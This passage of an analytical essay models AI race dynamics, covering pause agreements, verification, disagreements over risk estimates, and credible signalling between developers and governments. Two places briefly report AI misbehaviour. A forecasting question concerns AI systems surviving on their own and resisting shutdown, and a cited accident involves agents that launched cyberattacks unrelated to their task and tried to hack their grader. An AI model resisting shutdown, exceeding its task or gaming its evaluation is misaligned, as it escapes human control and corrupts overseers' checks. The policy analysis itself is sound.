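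An even split of the gains can be worth much more to a side than an even chance of taking everything. Suppose the favourite in the earlier example values resources as Forethought assumes, with total victory still worth 1 and a safe defeat 0.5. Half of the resources would be worth about 0.96 to it. With a 5% risk of disaster under the agreement, an even split is worth 0.91, more than the 0.9 it could expect from a race with no risk of disaster. The favourite would therefore accept an even split at any level of racing risk, although it would refuse an even chance of winning if the racing risk were below 21%.

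Under all of these schemes, a winner with a decisive strategic advantage could refuse to share what it promised. No court could force it to, and it wouldn't need to worry about its reputation. Forethought suggests that the two powers could grow in step so that neither gets far enough ahead to break the deal, or jointly build AI systems that enforce the terms. It is cautiously hopeful about these ideas, but acknowledges that one side might secretly develop the technology to break away. Sharing resources also wouldn't reassure a government that mainly fears its rival's political control.

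### Detecting a secret breach

Verification reduces the temptation to cheat and the fear that the other side is cheating. But inspections that prove a state is complying can reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who see this tradeoff as the main reason arms control is so rare. Treaties work best for weapons that inspectors can easily tell apart from civilian technology and that are not tied into the rest of a country's economy and armed forces.

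AI in general fails both tests. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would pass them, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and because no economy depends on superintelligence, which doesn't exist yet. They acknowledge that verification would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites, or if better algorithms greatly reduced the number of chips needed.

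The speed of detection matters too, because firms that can hide their progress until deployment are more tempted to cheat. If profits are the same as in the earlier example from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* and the hazard rate is constant, restraint can survive a detection delay about seven times as long at a hazard rate of 0.9 as at 0.6. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms let outside evaluators follow their internal research, so that rivals can learn of a breach before deployment.

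Gan calculates how much monitoring it takes to deter cheating. In an illustrative example, each country gets 2.5 if both keep the pause, 1.0 if both race and 3.2 if it cheats successfully. If inspectors discover the cheating in time, the other country restarts and both race again. A 32% chance of discovery makes cheating no better than keeping the pause. But a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time, so this level of monitoring offers little protection against a government that misjudges its interests.

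Deterrence also gets harder during the pause, because both countries continue to accumulate chips. At the start, a follower that cheated would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. After a year of the pause it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. The visible lead stays the same, but inspectors have less and less time to discover a breach. More intensive monitoring can make up for this until it costs more than the pause is worth, which happens after about 19 months in the example. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to about 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. If the leader needs two months to restart, the limit falls from 19 months to 11.

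The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause, which would need much cheaper or faster monitoring than in Gan's main example. Gan chose the payoffs without evidence of what governments value, so the exact dates mean little. The finding that the time to respond shrinks is more robust, as long as the number of chips keeps growing. An agreement could slow that shrinkage by limiting new chips as well as new AI systems.

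It is less clear how much a successful breach would matter. Gan counts cheating as successful once the follower catches up with the paused leader. But in the simulation, a leader that waited out a full 36-month pause would still reach the most advanced AI first, because its research is much faster. The follower's temporary lead would be decisive only if the follower could use it before the leader caught up.

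## How differing risk estimates block a slowdown

If two governments disagree about how dangerous it would be to build very powerful AI, one may want a pause that the other would break. Good inspections can show that a rival has stopped building it, but they can't make the governments agree about the danger.

### When only one side is worried enough to stop

Suppose two governments both value a pause at 0.9, so each would build the AI while the other paused only if it thought the risk of disaster was below 10%. One puts the risk at 20% and would keep the pause, because building alone is worth only 0.8 to it. Its rival puts the risk at 2%, values building alone at 0.98, and would break the pause.

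A worried government that knows what its rival believes can predict that its rival will build anyway. If the government expects a one-in-five chance of disaster, has an enmity of 0.5 and has an even chance of winning, standing aside while the rival builds is worth 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.40. Racing is worth 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.60. It therefore races, although it thinks a race is far worse than the pause.

The rival would also prefer the pause to a race, which it values at about 0.74 (0.98 × 0.75). It breaks the pause only because it hopes to build while the other side holds back. It would do better to keep the pause if it thought the other side had more than about a 33% chance of finding out in time and racing too. Verification can therefore sustain an agreement even when one side's risk estimate is ten times the other's, provided that a cheater expects to end up in a race.

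A worried government with little enmity might not race at all, though its rival would still build the AI. At an enmity of 0.1, the government would stand aside if it thought the rival's solo project carried less than about a 16% risk, compared with 20% for a race.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a choice between pausing and racing in which racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Each state has two thresholds for how bad a catastrophe must be before it will pause, one that applies if its rival pauses and another if its rival races. Depending on where the states stand relative to these thresholds, both pause, both race, or either outcome is stable and trust decides between them. In a fourth case, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion", the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the laggard races because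 it sees a small chance to overtake.

Both states in this model think a catastrophe would be equally bad, so they behave differently only because one is ahead. Two evenly matched states could also behave differently if they disagreed about how bad it would be. For example, two governments might agree that the risk is 15%, but one thinks disaster would be 4 times as bad as winning is good and the other thinks it would be 19 times as bad. Their crossovers are then 20% and 5%, so only the second government would favor a pause.

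Roussel and colleagues argue that growing concern makes a moratorium more plausible, because governments act on the danger they perceive. Their evidence includes a poll in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But both governments have to be concerned enough to stop. If concern grows in only one country, its government becomes more likely to keep to a moratorium but has no new reason to trust that the other will.

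Firms that agree to slow down could disagree about when to start. In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, both firms always know exactly how far safety research has progressed, but real firms don't. If one firm thinks safety research is a year further along than its rival does, it may keep racing after the rival thinks both should have slowed, while sincerely believing it is keeping its promise.

### When both sides expect to win

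Two governments with the same estimate of the risk can still reject a good agreement because each expects to win the race. The earlier agreement, which carries a 5% risk of disaster and gives each side an even chance of winning later, is worth about 0.71 to a party with an enmity of 0.5. If both governments put the risk of disaster in a race at 15%, and each thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, each values the race at 0.85 × 0.9, or about 0.77, and rejects the agreement.

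The two sides cannot both have an 80% chance of winning. If the true odds are even, the race is worth only 0.64 to each, and both have turned down an agreement worth 0.71. If one side does have an 80% chance, it is right to refuse, but the other has given up 0.71 for a race worth 0.51. Changing the odds in the agreement wouldn't help, because each side would demand at least a 61% chance of winning.

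Political scientists have long debated whether this kind of mutual optimism causes wars. *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (Slantchev and Tarar, 2011) quotes the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who argued that wars usually begin when two sides have "conflicting estimates of their bargaining power". Suppose two countries dispute a territory, each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each a tenth of the territory's value. Each will demand at least 60% of the territory, so no division satisfies both.

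*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) examines how leaders who weigh the costs and risks of war can still end up fighting. This is puzzling because war is wasteful. If two countries agreed that one had a 70% chance of winning and the other 30%, and each would lose the equivalent of 10% of the territory by fighting, both would prefer any division that gave the stronger country between 60% and 80% of the territory. If they disagreed about the odds, there might be no division that both preferred to war.

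Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, objected that rational leaders should learn from each other's willingness to fight. In their example, Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, each pays a small fee and the higher number wins. Suppose each plans to play with a 4 or higher. If Bob agrees to play, he must have at least a 4, so Alice's 4 can at best tie and she should refuse. The same is true for Bob. Once both refuse to play with a 4, a 5 can at best tie as well. That leaves only a 6, and two players with 6s would tie and lose their fees, so neither should ever agree to play.

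Fey and Ramsay proved that, under certain conditions, the same reasoning rules out war by mutual optimism, even if leaders sometimes ignore bad news. The two sides must start with the same beliefs and differ only because of private information. Either side must also be able to prevent war by insisting on a settlement.

An AI race does not fit the second condition, because either side can start racing alone. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, found that when either side alone can choose to fight, mutual optimism is neither necessary nor sufficient for war. In the AI example, one overconfident government is enough to block the agreement. If the true odds are even and only one government knows it, the other will still refuse.

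Slantchev and Tarar defend Blainey's explanation. They argue that no country can impose peace on an opponent that would rather fight, and show how optimism can lead rational governments to war. In their model, one government makes a final offer without knowing whether its opponent is strong or weak. Suppose a strong opponent would win 80% of the time and a weak one 40%, and that each side again loses the equivalent of 10% of the territory by fighting. An offer of 70% of the territory guarantees peace, while an offer of 30% satisfies only a weak opponent. The government does better with the low offer whenever it thinks the chance of facing a strong opponent is below two-thirds. It knowingly risks war because the territory it could save outweighs that risk. The leader in an AI race could offer a laggard poor terms for the same reason.

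The condition that both sides start with the same beliefs is doubtful too. Nobody has seen a race to superintelligence finish, so two governments may disagree about who would win even if neither has secret information. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that measurements of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. They expect parties to disagree about how AI affects the balance of power.

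A rival's refusal to slow down is also harder to interpret than Bob's willingness to play, because the rival may expect to win easily or may only think a race would be fairly safe. For example, a rival with an enmity of 0.5 might put the danger at 2% in a race and 0.5% under the agreement. It would then refuse an agreement that gave it even odds of winning if it thought its chance of winning a race was just 53%.

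### When each thinks it is the safer developer

A developer may race because it thinks disaster is more likely if someone else builds the AI. Tan adds this belief to his model. Let π_self be the probability the developer gives to its own AI being safe, and π_rival the probability it gives to its rival's. When the winner takes everything, the gain from going first instead of second is

π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival).

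Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. It grows with D, the harm from a disaster. D had no effect on the decision when both developers were equally safe.

In the earlier example, deployment cost 1, the AI was worth 10 to the winner, each party would lose 100 in a disaster, and the developer's AI had an 80% chance of being safe. Suppose the developer thinks its rival's AI has only a 70% chance. Going first is then worth −13 to the developer, and going second is worth −30. Of the 17 it gains by going first, 7 comes from winning and 10 from preventing the more dangerous deployment (the saviour premium). A worse disaster would give the developer more reason to go first, because it thinks its rival's AI is riskier. If disaster were ten times worse, the gain would be 107, with 100 of it coming from the saviour premium.

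If the developer thinks its AI is just one percentage point safer than its rival's, the premium is 1, which covers the whole cost of deployment. The developer would then want to go first for any positive prize, even if it didn't dislike its rival. Tan attributes this reasoning to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

The rival may believe the same about itself. Each developer then thinks it is protecting the world from the other, and at least one of them is wrong. The premium also depends on the rival going ahead. If the rival would hold back, waiting is worth 0 instead of −30, while going first is still worth −13. So in this example, believing that its own AI is safer gives the developer no reason to break a pause that its rival is keeping.

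Supporters of racing can reply that some developers really are safer. If nobody can stop the rival, and the developer's AI carries a 20% risk rather than the rival's 30%, going first lowers the risk for everyone, so an impartial outsider would want the safer developer to win. This argument is part of Aschenbrenner's case for a long American lead. Rendall and colleagues answer that he assumes an American government would treat safety as an important goal, while the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment. They also doubt that the United States could count on reaching superintelligence before China launched a preventive war.

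A developer that is safer than its rival can still make the world less safe by racing. Suppose the rival's project would carry a 20% risk if it had no competitor and a 30% risk if it had to hurry. The safer developer can keep its own risk to 20% even in a race, and has a 60% chance of winning. If it races, the total risk is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 30%, or 24%, which is 4 percentage points higher than if it had stayed out. Even if it were certain to win, racing would not reduce the risk below 20%.

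To show that its lead lowers the risk, a developer would need evidence from people other than its own staff. Independent evaluators could test both developers' systems and safeguards by the same methods, ideally while both were under pressure to release. The developer's record would also matter, particularly whether it had ever used a lead to delay a system when the delay meant losing money or position. Whether its racing made rivals hurry is the hardest thing to establish. Their speed before and after it entered the race would be some evidence, although nobody can observe how fast they would have gone without it.

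### When the least worried developer decides

A slowdown can fail if just one developer underestimates the danger. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. Every member wants what is best for all, but each separately estimates whether the action is worthwhile, with some random error. If each member acts on its own estimate, the most optimistic member decides for the group. A larger group is more likely to include someone optimistic enough to act when nobody should.

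Many people in the nineteenth century could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

To apply the model to AI, suppose that the true risk of disaster is 20%, that developers' estimates are independent and normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and that a developer proceeds if its estimate is below 10%. Each developer then has about a 16% chance of proceeding. With five developers, the chance that none proceeds is 0.84^5, or about 42%, so the chance that at least one proceeds is about 58%. Developers that proceed estimate the risk at about 5% on average.

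In practice, errors in risk estimates are correlated because developers read the same research, hire from the same universities and use similar tests. The table shows how much this correlation matters.

| Developers | Chance that at least one proceeds if errors are independent | If half the variance is shared | If all make the same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 29% | 25% | 16% |
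| 5 | 58% | 41% | 16% |
| 10 | 82% | 54% | 16% |

Correlation makes a lone optimist less likely, but it also makes it more likely that everyone underestimates the danger together.

Tan's saviour premium is a different problem from the unilateralist's curse, although Tan describes it as a form of the curse. Bostrom and colleagues' account of the curse assumes that an action has the same value whoever takes it. The curse would therefore affect even developers who thought one another equally safe and had no wish to win.

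The same problem arises when any one participant can block a plan, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution. A slowdown can be blocked this way if a single developer that keeps going can cause the disaster or make the others resume. In the example with independent errors, a slowdown that needed all five developers would fail 58% of the time, even though the average estimate was exactly right.

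Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position conform more to the group. One way is to vote. If the five developers in the example proceeded only when at least three had estimates below 10%, they would proceed about 3% of the time. Without communicating, each could instead demand stronger evidence before acting. For the five together to be as cautious as a single developer with a 10% limit, each would have to proceed only if its own estimate was below about 2%.

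Armstrong (2016) replied that society often benefits from people who ignore the majority. Most new ventures fail, so a warning against overconfidence may be good advice for an individual entrepreneur, but everyone gains from the few that succeed. This is a good defence of entrepreneurs whose failures mainly hurt themselves and their investors, but it doesn't apply to a venture whose failure could kill everyone, because no later success could make up for it.

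A more serious difficulty is that competing AI developers don't all want what is best for everyone. A government with high enmity toward its rival would not obey a vote that left that rival in the lead, and a government could vote for restraint while secretly planning to proceed whatever the result. Laboratories within one country can conform to the group more easily, because the law could bind all of them. Bostrom and colleagues note that national laws can still leave the same problem between countries, since the most optimistic country is the most likely to permit the action.

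The physicist Joseph Rotblat, one of their examples, acted on an estimate of his rival. In 1939 he realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first vowed to tell nobody. After war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which set off the British project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Better evidence about how destructive a bomb would be might not have changed his decision to tell colleagues, because he feared a German bomb for its destructiveness.

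### What better evidence about the danger would change

Better evidence would help most when governments are on opposite sides of the 10% crossover. They wouldn't have to agree on a figure. If one government's estimate rose from 2% to 15% and the other's rose from 20% to 40%, both would be above the crossover and would keep a pause they trusted. Evidence that the risk was 2% would also end the disagreement, but it would give both a reason to break the pause.

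It would do less to reduce overconfidence about who will win. Two governments that each expect to win need evidence about each other's capabilities. Even if both remained overconfident, a high enough risk, above about 21% in the earlier example, could lead them to accept even odds.

When each developer thinks it is the safer one, general evidence of danger could make a slowdown harder. If the evidence lowered both AIs' chances of being safe by the same amount, the saviour premium would stay the same, and if it showed that disaster would be worse than they had thought, the premium would grow. The developers need evidence that compares the safety of their AIs. Suppose both accepted that one developer's AI had an 80% chance of being safe and the other's only 70%. With the earlier figures, the less safe developer would get −24 by going first and −20 by letting the safer one go first, so it would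 step back. A prize above about 15.7, instead of 10, would keep it racing.

More precise estimates would also weaken the unilateralist's curse. If the standard deviation of the errors fell from 10 points to 5, the chance that at least one of five developers proceeded would drop from 58% to 11%. This assumes the estimates still centre on the true risk of 20%. If all five relied on the same flawed test and their estimates centred on 10%, each would proceed half the time, however precise the test was.

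## What one side can learn from a rival's risk assessment

A rival's risk estimate helps a government predict what the rival will do. It is also evidence about the danger itself, if the rival knows something the government doesn't. These two uses can lead to opposite choices.

Suppose a government puts the risk of disaster at 8% and values a pause at 0.9. Building alone is worth 0.92 to it, so it would break the pause. It then learns that its rival puts the risk at 20%. This makes breaking the pause more attractive, because a rival that worried will probably hold back and leave the government to build alone. But it also suggests that 8% is too low. If the government moved halfway to its rival's figure, to 14%, building alone would be worth only 0.86 and it would keep the pause.

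A rival's risk estimate can help predict its behavior even when it reveals nothing about the actual danger. For example, a rival that has talked itself into believing the risk is 2% will probably act on that figure, even though it has no special knowledge of the danger.

### When two estimates should become one

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that if two people reason perfectly from the same starting beliefs, and their current estimates are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal, even if the two have since learned different things. Common knowledge means that each knows both estimates, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. If two such people give different estimates, the difference can come only from their evidence, so each should adjust to the other's estimate. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that they will eventually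 agree if they take turns announcing their revised estimates.

Suppose two governments both start with a risk estimate of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and each then runs a secret test. The first gets a result that is three times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is safe, which raises its odds to 3 to 9, or a 25% risk. The second gets a result that is half as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is safe, which lowers its odds to 0.5 to 9, or about 5%. If both report their new estimates honestly, each can work out what the other's test showed. Applying both results to the starting odds gives 1.5 to 9, or about 14%. If both value a pause at 0.9, only the first would have kept the pause before they shared estimates, but both would keep it afterward.

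Pooling evidence is different from averaging estimates. If the second test had been as alarming as the first, each government would have estimated the risk at 25%, and pooling their evidence should have raised the estimate to 50%. But if both had relied on the same test without realising it, the right figure would still have been 25%. A government therefore needs to know roughly what a rival's estimate is based on.

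Philosophers have debated a related case, in which two equally capable people draw different conclusions from the same evidence. In an example by David Christensen, two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one calculates that each person owes $43 while the other gets $45. Both should become less confident. Adam Elga argued more generally that people should give such a peer's opinion as much weight as their own. Thomas Kelly objected that whoever reasoned correctly from the evidence has better grounds for keeping their original view.

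Elga's view seems right for the restaurant bill, because both friends have a long record of doing sums correctly. But nobody has a record of predicting whether superintelligence causes human extinction. Elga also accepted that people in messier disputes may disagree about so many connected questions that they don't regard each other as peers. Two rival governments could easily be in that position, since they would probably disagree about each other's motives and competence as well as about AI.

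### Why rivals may stay apart

Aumann's theorem does not apply to people who start from different beliefs. If the second government had started at 1% instead of 10%, sharing both test results would leave it at about 1.5%, while the first would be at 14%. Neither would have made a mistake, but they would still disagree about whether to keep the pause.

Self-interest can also distort an estimate. According to the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, people who found companies tend to overestimate their chances of success, and those who took the danger from AI most seriously in 2015 did not found AI companies. It compares AI founders' risk estimates to a first-time bridge builder's assurance that there is only a 20% chance of running into problems. It also mentions that Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, was a smoker, and that others used his work to dispute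 that cigarettes caused lung cancer.

Self-interest can push estimates up too. The supplement suggests that executives in 2015 could attract attention and tens of millions of dollars by saying that AI might end the world, and that some of them didn't really believe it. If this guess about their motives is right, their stated figures were poor evidence about both the danger and what they would do. Even a sincere estimate may be too vague to help. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, once put the chance of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." A party with a 10% crossover would break a pause at 5% and keep it at 50%.

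### What happened when forecasters exchanged arguments

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. It brought together experts on those threats and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions) and offered them money for persuading others. Few people changed their minds, according to the results, which were published in July 2023 and summarised in the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

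People who rated the risk from AI as high also tended to rate the risks from pandemics and nuclear war as high, so some of the disagreement probably came from their general outlook. The format may also have mattered. One participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies in written discussions with mostly anonymous teammates.

In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, and the 11 worried participants were all experts. They spent eight weeks reading, arguing online and talking on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. By the end, they could summarise each other's arguments well.

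The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Arguments seem to have caused little of this small change. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

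The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might narrow their disagreement. One of the best was whether an evaluator would find that AI systems could survive on their own and resist being shut down, but they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. Another informative question for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds, so participants treated other people's opinions as evidence, at least when they trusted those people.

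The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants pointed out that more intelligent species had often driven others extinct. The two groups seem to have started from different beliefs. The institute chose people because they disagreed strongly, so the study provides little evidence about people who are less committed. Rival governments might find it even harder to agree, since each would also wonder whether the other was trying to slow it down.

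Even a compromise between these groups' initial estimates, 0.10% and 25%, would not have settled whether to support a pause, because there is more than one way to compromise. The average is about 12.6%. But the groups could instead choose the probability whose odds are as many times higher than the sceptics' as they are lower than the worried group's, which is about 1.8%. If the crossover is 10%, keeping a pause is the better choice at 12.6%, and breaking it is the better choice at 1.8%.

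The wording of a question can also affect the answer. When the institute surveyed the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. An institute employee, speaking personally, thought this would affect experts and superforecasters less. Two governments should still check that they are answering the same question before concluding that they disagree.

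Events have since given the sceptics some reason to reconsider. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the tournament's participants underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. Across the 38 questions with known answers, which also covered other subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the share of experts who thought AI would most likely be the technology of the century rose from 38% to 53% between two surveys of the same people.

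The Forecasting Research Institute's latest survey of experts, from May and June 2026, asked about a catastrophe caused by AI that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance at 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The median forecasts from four leading AI models in September were higher, at 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, though their individual figures for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. These figures can't be compared directly with the 2023 estimates, which concerned a much worse outcome.

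In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the experts' median estimate for 2100 was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Two governments might therefore disagree about the danger mainly because they expect different rates of progress. They could settle that part of the disagreement by watching what AI can do.

### Why people discount a competitor's warning

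In his 1995 article on war, Fearon argued that governments often cannot resolve disagreements by talking, because each has private information and an incentive to misrepresent it. A state may exaggerate its strength to get a better settlement, and an AI developer may similarly exaggerate the danger of AI to slow its competitors, or understate it to avoid regulation.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is dangerous. A neutral evaluator would warn of danger 90% of the time if AI were dangerous and 10% of the time if it were safe, so its warning should raise the listener's estimate to 50%. A competitor might also warn 90% of the time if AI were dangerous, but because it would gain if the listener slowed down, it might warn 60% of the time if AI were safe. Its warning should raise the estimate only to about 14%.

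AI companies face this kind of suspicion in public. After Anthropic's head of alignment science put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that such figures sound scientific but have no data behind them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledges that Anthropic's warnings have led people to accuse it of hype and of seeking regulation that suits it. He also writes that coordinated slowing could preserve the United States' lead. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that preserving this lead was the purpose of slowing.

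Fearon argued that a signal is convincing if a bluffer would be unwilling to send it. Suppose two evenly matched developers have an enmity of 0.5, and one warns the other of danger while privately thinking the risk is only 2%. Racing is worth 0.735 to the sender. If the warning frightens its rival into slowing down alone, the sender's chance of winning might rise to 80%, which would make the race worth 0.88. If the sender has to slow down too, and the odds stay even, it can gain at most 0.015 by bluffing.

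A sincere sender might think that slowing down together would cut the risk from 20% to 5%. That would raise the value of its position from 0.60 to 0.71, a gain of about 0.11. So if slowing down costs the sender between 0.015 and 0.11, in lost revenue for example, only a sincere sender would offer it. The signal is weaker if the slowdown would improve the sender's odds of winning, as it might for a leader worried about being overtaken.

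Stopping profitable work, delaying a finished model and admitting inspectors are more convincing than a stated probability. The voluntary steps that Anthropic has begun to take are better evidence of sincerity than Amodei's essay, to the extent that they require the company to give something up. But such a sacrifice shows only that a developer believes its own warning, and the developer could still be wrong about the danger.

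### When the evidence would help the rival

A developer could let its rival examine the evidence, but the evidence may help the rival build faster. Fearon described a similar problem in war, where a state that reveals its plans to prove its strength may lose the advantage those plans gave it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how difficult this is in practice. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave it data on training, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. Even with this access, METR's range for the speedup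 was wide, from roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could disclose that there were redactions and describe them in general terms. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop AI R&D from accelerating, the part an outsider would most want to check.

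A committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the company could not share the missing information, which he called highly commercially sensitive, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." The same redactions would serve both to avoid speeding up a dangerous race and to protect the company's own lead, so an outsider cannot tell how much each motive mattered.

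Full disclosure might not have settled the matter either. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its researchers and Anthropic's remained very uncertain.

Outside scrutiny still suggests that Anthropic was more cautious about the pace of its research in public than in private, which is the opposite of hype. In the public version of a report, Anthropic said in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version said it was plausible that the speed-up had passed two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR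 (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied too heavily on a weak survey.

Mowshowitz thinks the November findings should have surprised few people, because insiders had been saying for some time that their private information was alarming. That is a fair criticism of anyone who had ignored the warnings altogether, but outsiders had no good way to tell a sincere warning from an exaggerated one until someone independent looked at the data. And although the findings confirm that progress had sped up, they don't show how likely a disaster is.

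A rival that reads the assessment learns that AI may soon become more dangerous. It also learns that a competitor is moving quickly and that using AI to do AI research works. Like other information about capabilities, this could make the rival hurry. The redactions keep it from copying Anthropic's methods, but they can't hide that those methods work.

Some evidence of danger is easier to share. A developer could give its tests for deception or attempts to escape control to rivals, who could run them on their own models without trusting the developer. Accidents can also provide evidence that doesn't depend on a competitor's word. Amodei cites one involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them.

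For evidence that has to stay secret, Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with employee-level access, as supervisors do in some banks. The evaluators could report whether a company was keeping its commitments without publishing its methods. This would help most when the companies involved trust the same evaluator. The Chinese government would have little reason to trust an American nonprofit whose report an American company could redact, and an American company would be reluctant to give Chinese inspectors the same access.

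### Acting on a rival's estimate

If the rival's estimate is higher, a government should find out why. It should raise its own estimate if the rival has evidence it lacks, or has made real sacrifices because of the danger. If this takes the government above its crossover, both sides can keep a pause, provided that each can check on the other. If the government's estimate stays at 8%, it will still be tempted to cheat, but a worried rival that finds out in time will probably race. With an enmity of 0.5 and even odds of winning a race, the government would get 0.92 by cheating successfully, 0.69 from a race and 0.9 by keeping the pause. Cheating is therefore worse than keeping the pause if the chance of discovery exceeds about 9%.

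If the rival's estimate of the risk is lower than the government's, the government shouldn't rely on the rival's promise to pause. It needs inspections quick enough to convince the rival that cheating would lead to a race, and it should offer evidence of danger that the rival can test for itself. It should lower its own estimate only if the rival seems to have reassuring evidence, since the rival may just have more to gain from going ahead. The government may also need to raise its estimate of the risk from the rival's project, because a developer that sees little danger will probably take fewer precautions.

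If the government doesn't know its rival's risk estimate, it has learned nothing new about the danger and should keep its own estimate. It shouldn't assume that the rival shares that estimate. The rival's spending on safety, and whether it has ever delayed a system to its own disadvantage, are better guides to what it will do. If the government's own estimate is only just above its crossover, it will also need good inspections before it can trust a pause.

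## What AI companies and governments have estimated and decided

Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who run two of the leading AI companies, have each put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more, and both have kept building. They may expect a rival to build the AI anyway, value a pause less than the earlier examples assume, or not believe their own figures. In late 2026, after an alarming accident, several company heads called for a slowdown, and their conduct since is some evidence about their reasons for having kept building.

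### Estimates of the danger

Public estimates cover different outcomes, so they are hard to compare. In October 2023, Amodei told the podcaster Logan Bartlett that the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation was 10% to 25%. He was counting misuse and conflict between countries as well as AI that escapes control. At a conference in March 2024, Musk put the chance of AI ending humanity at 10% to 20%. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, discussed the danger with the podcaster Lex Fridman, but neither gave a number.

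Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median estimate was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Another group was asked about the same outcome happening because humans could not control AI, and their median was 10%. Failure to control AI is only one way AI could cause this outcome, so the second estimate should not be higher than the first, and the gap is probably another effect of wording.

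Political leaders have avoided putting numbers on the risk. In September 2026, Donald Trump said that people warning about AI were "bringing up things that won't happen" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). At two meetings with Trump, Xi Jinping called for AI to stay under human control (The Business Times, 2026, *‘Under human control’*; EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*).

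| Who | When | Estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | March 2023 | "Some chance" | AI kills everyone |
| Amodei | October 2023 | 10–25% | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation |
| AI researchers | Late 2023 | 5% (median) | Extinction or permanent, severe loss of human power |
| Musk | March 2024 | 10–20% | AI ends humanity |
| Hassabis | July 2025 | No figure, but above zero | AI catastrophe |
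| Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Trump | September 2026 | No figure | Dismissed the warnings |
| Xi | September and November 2026 | No figure | Called for human control of AI |

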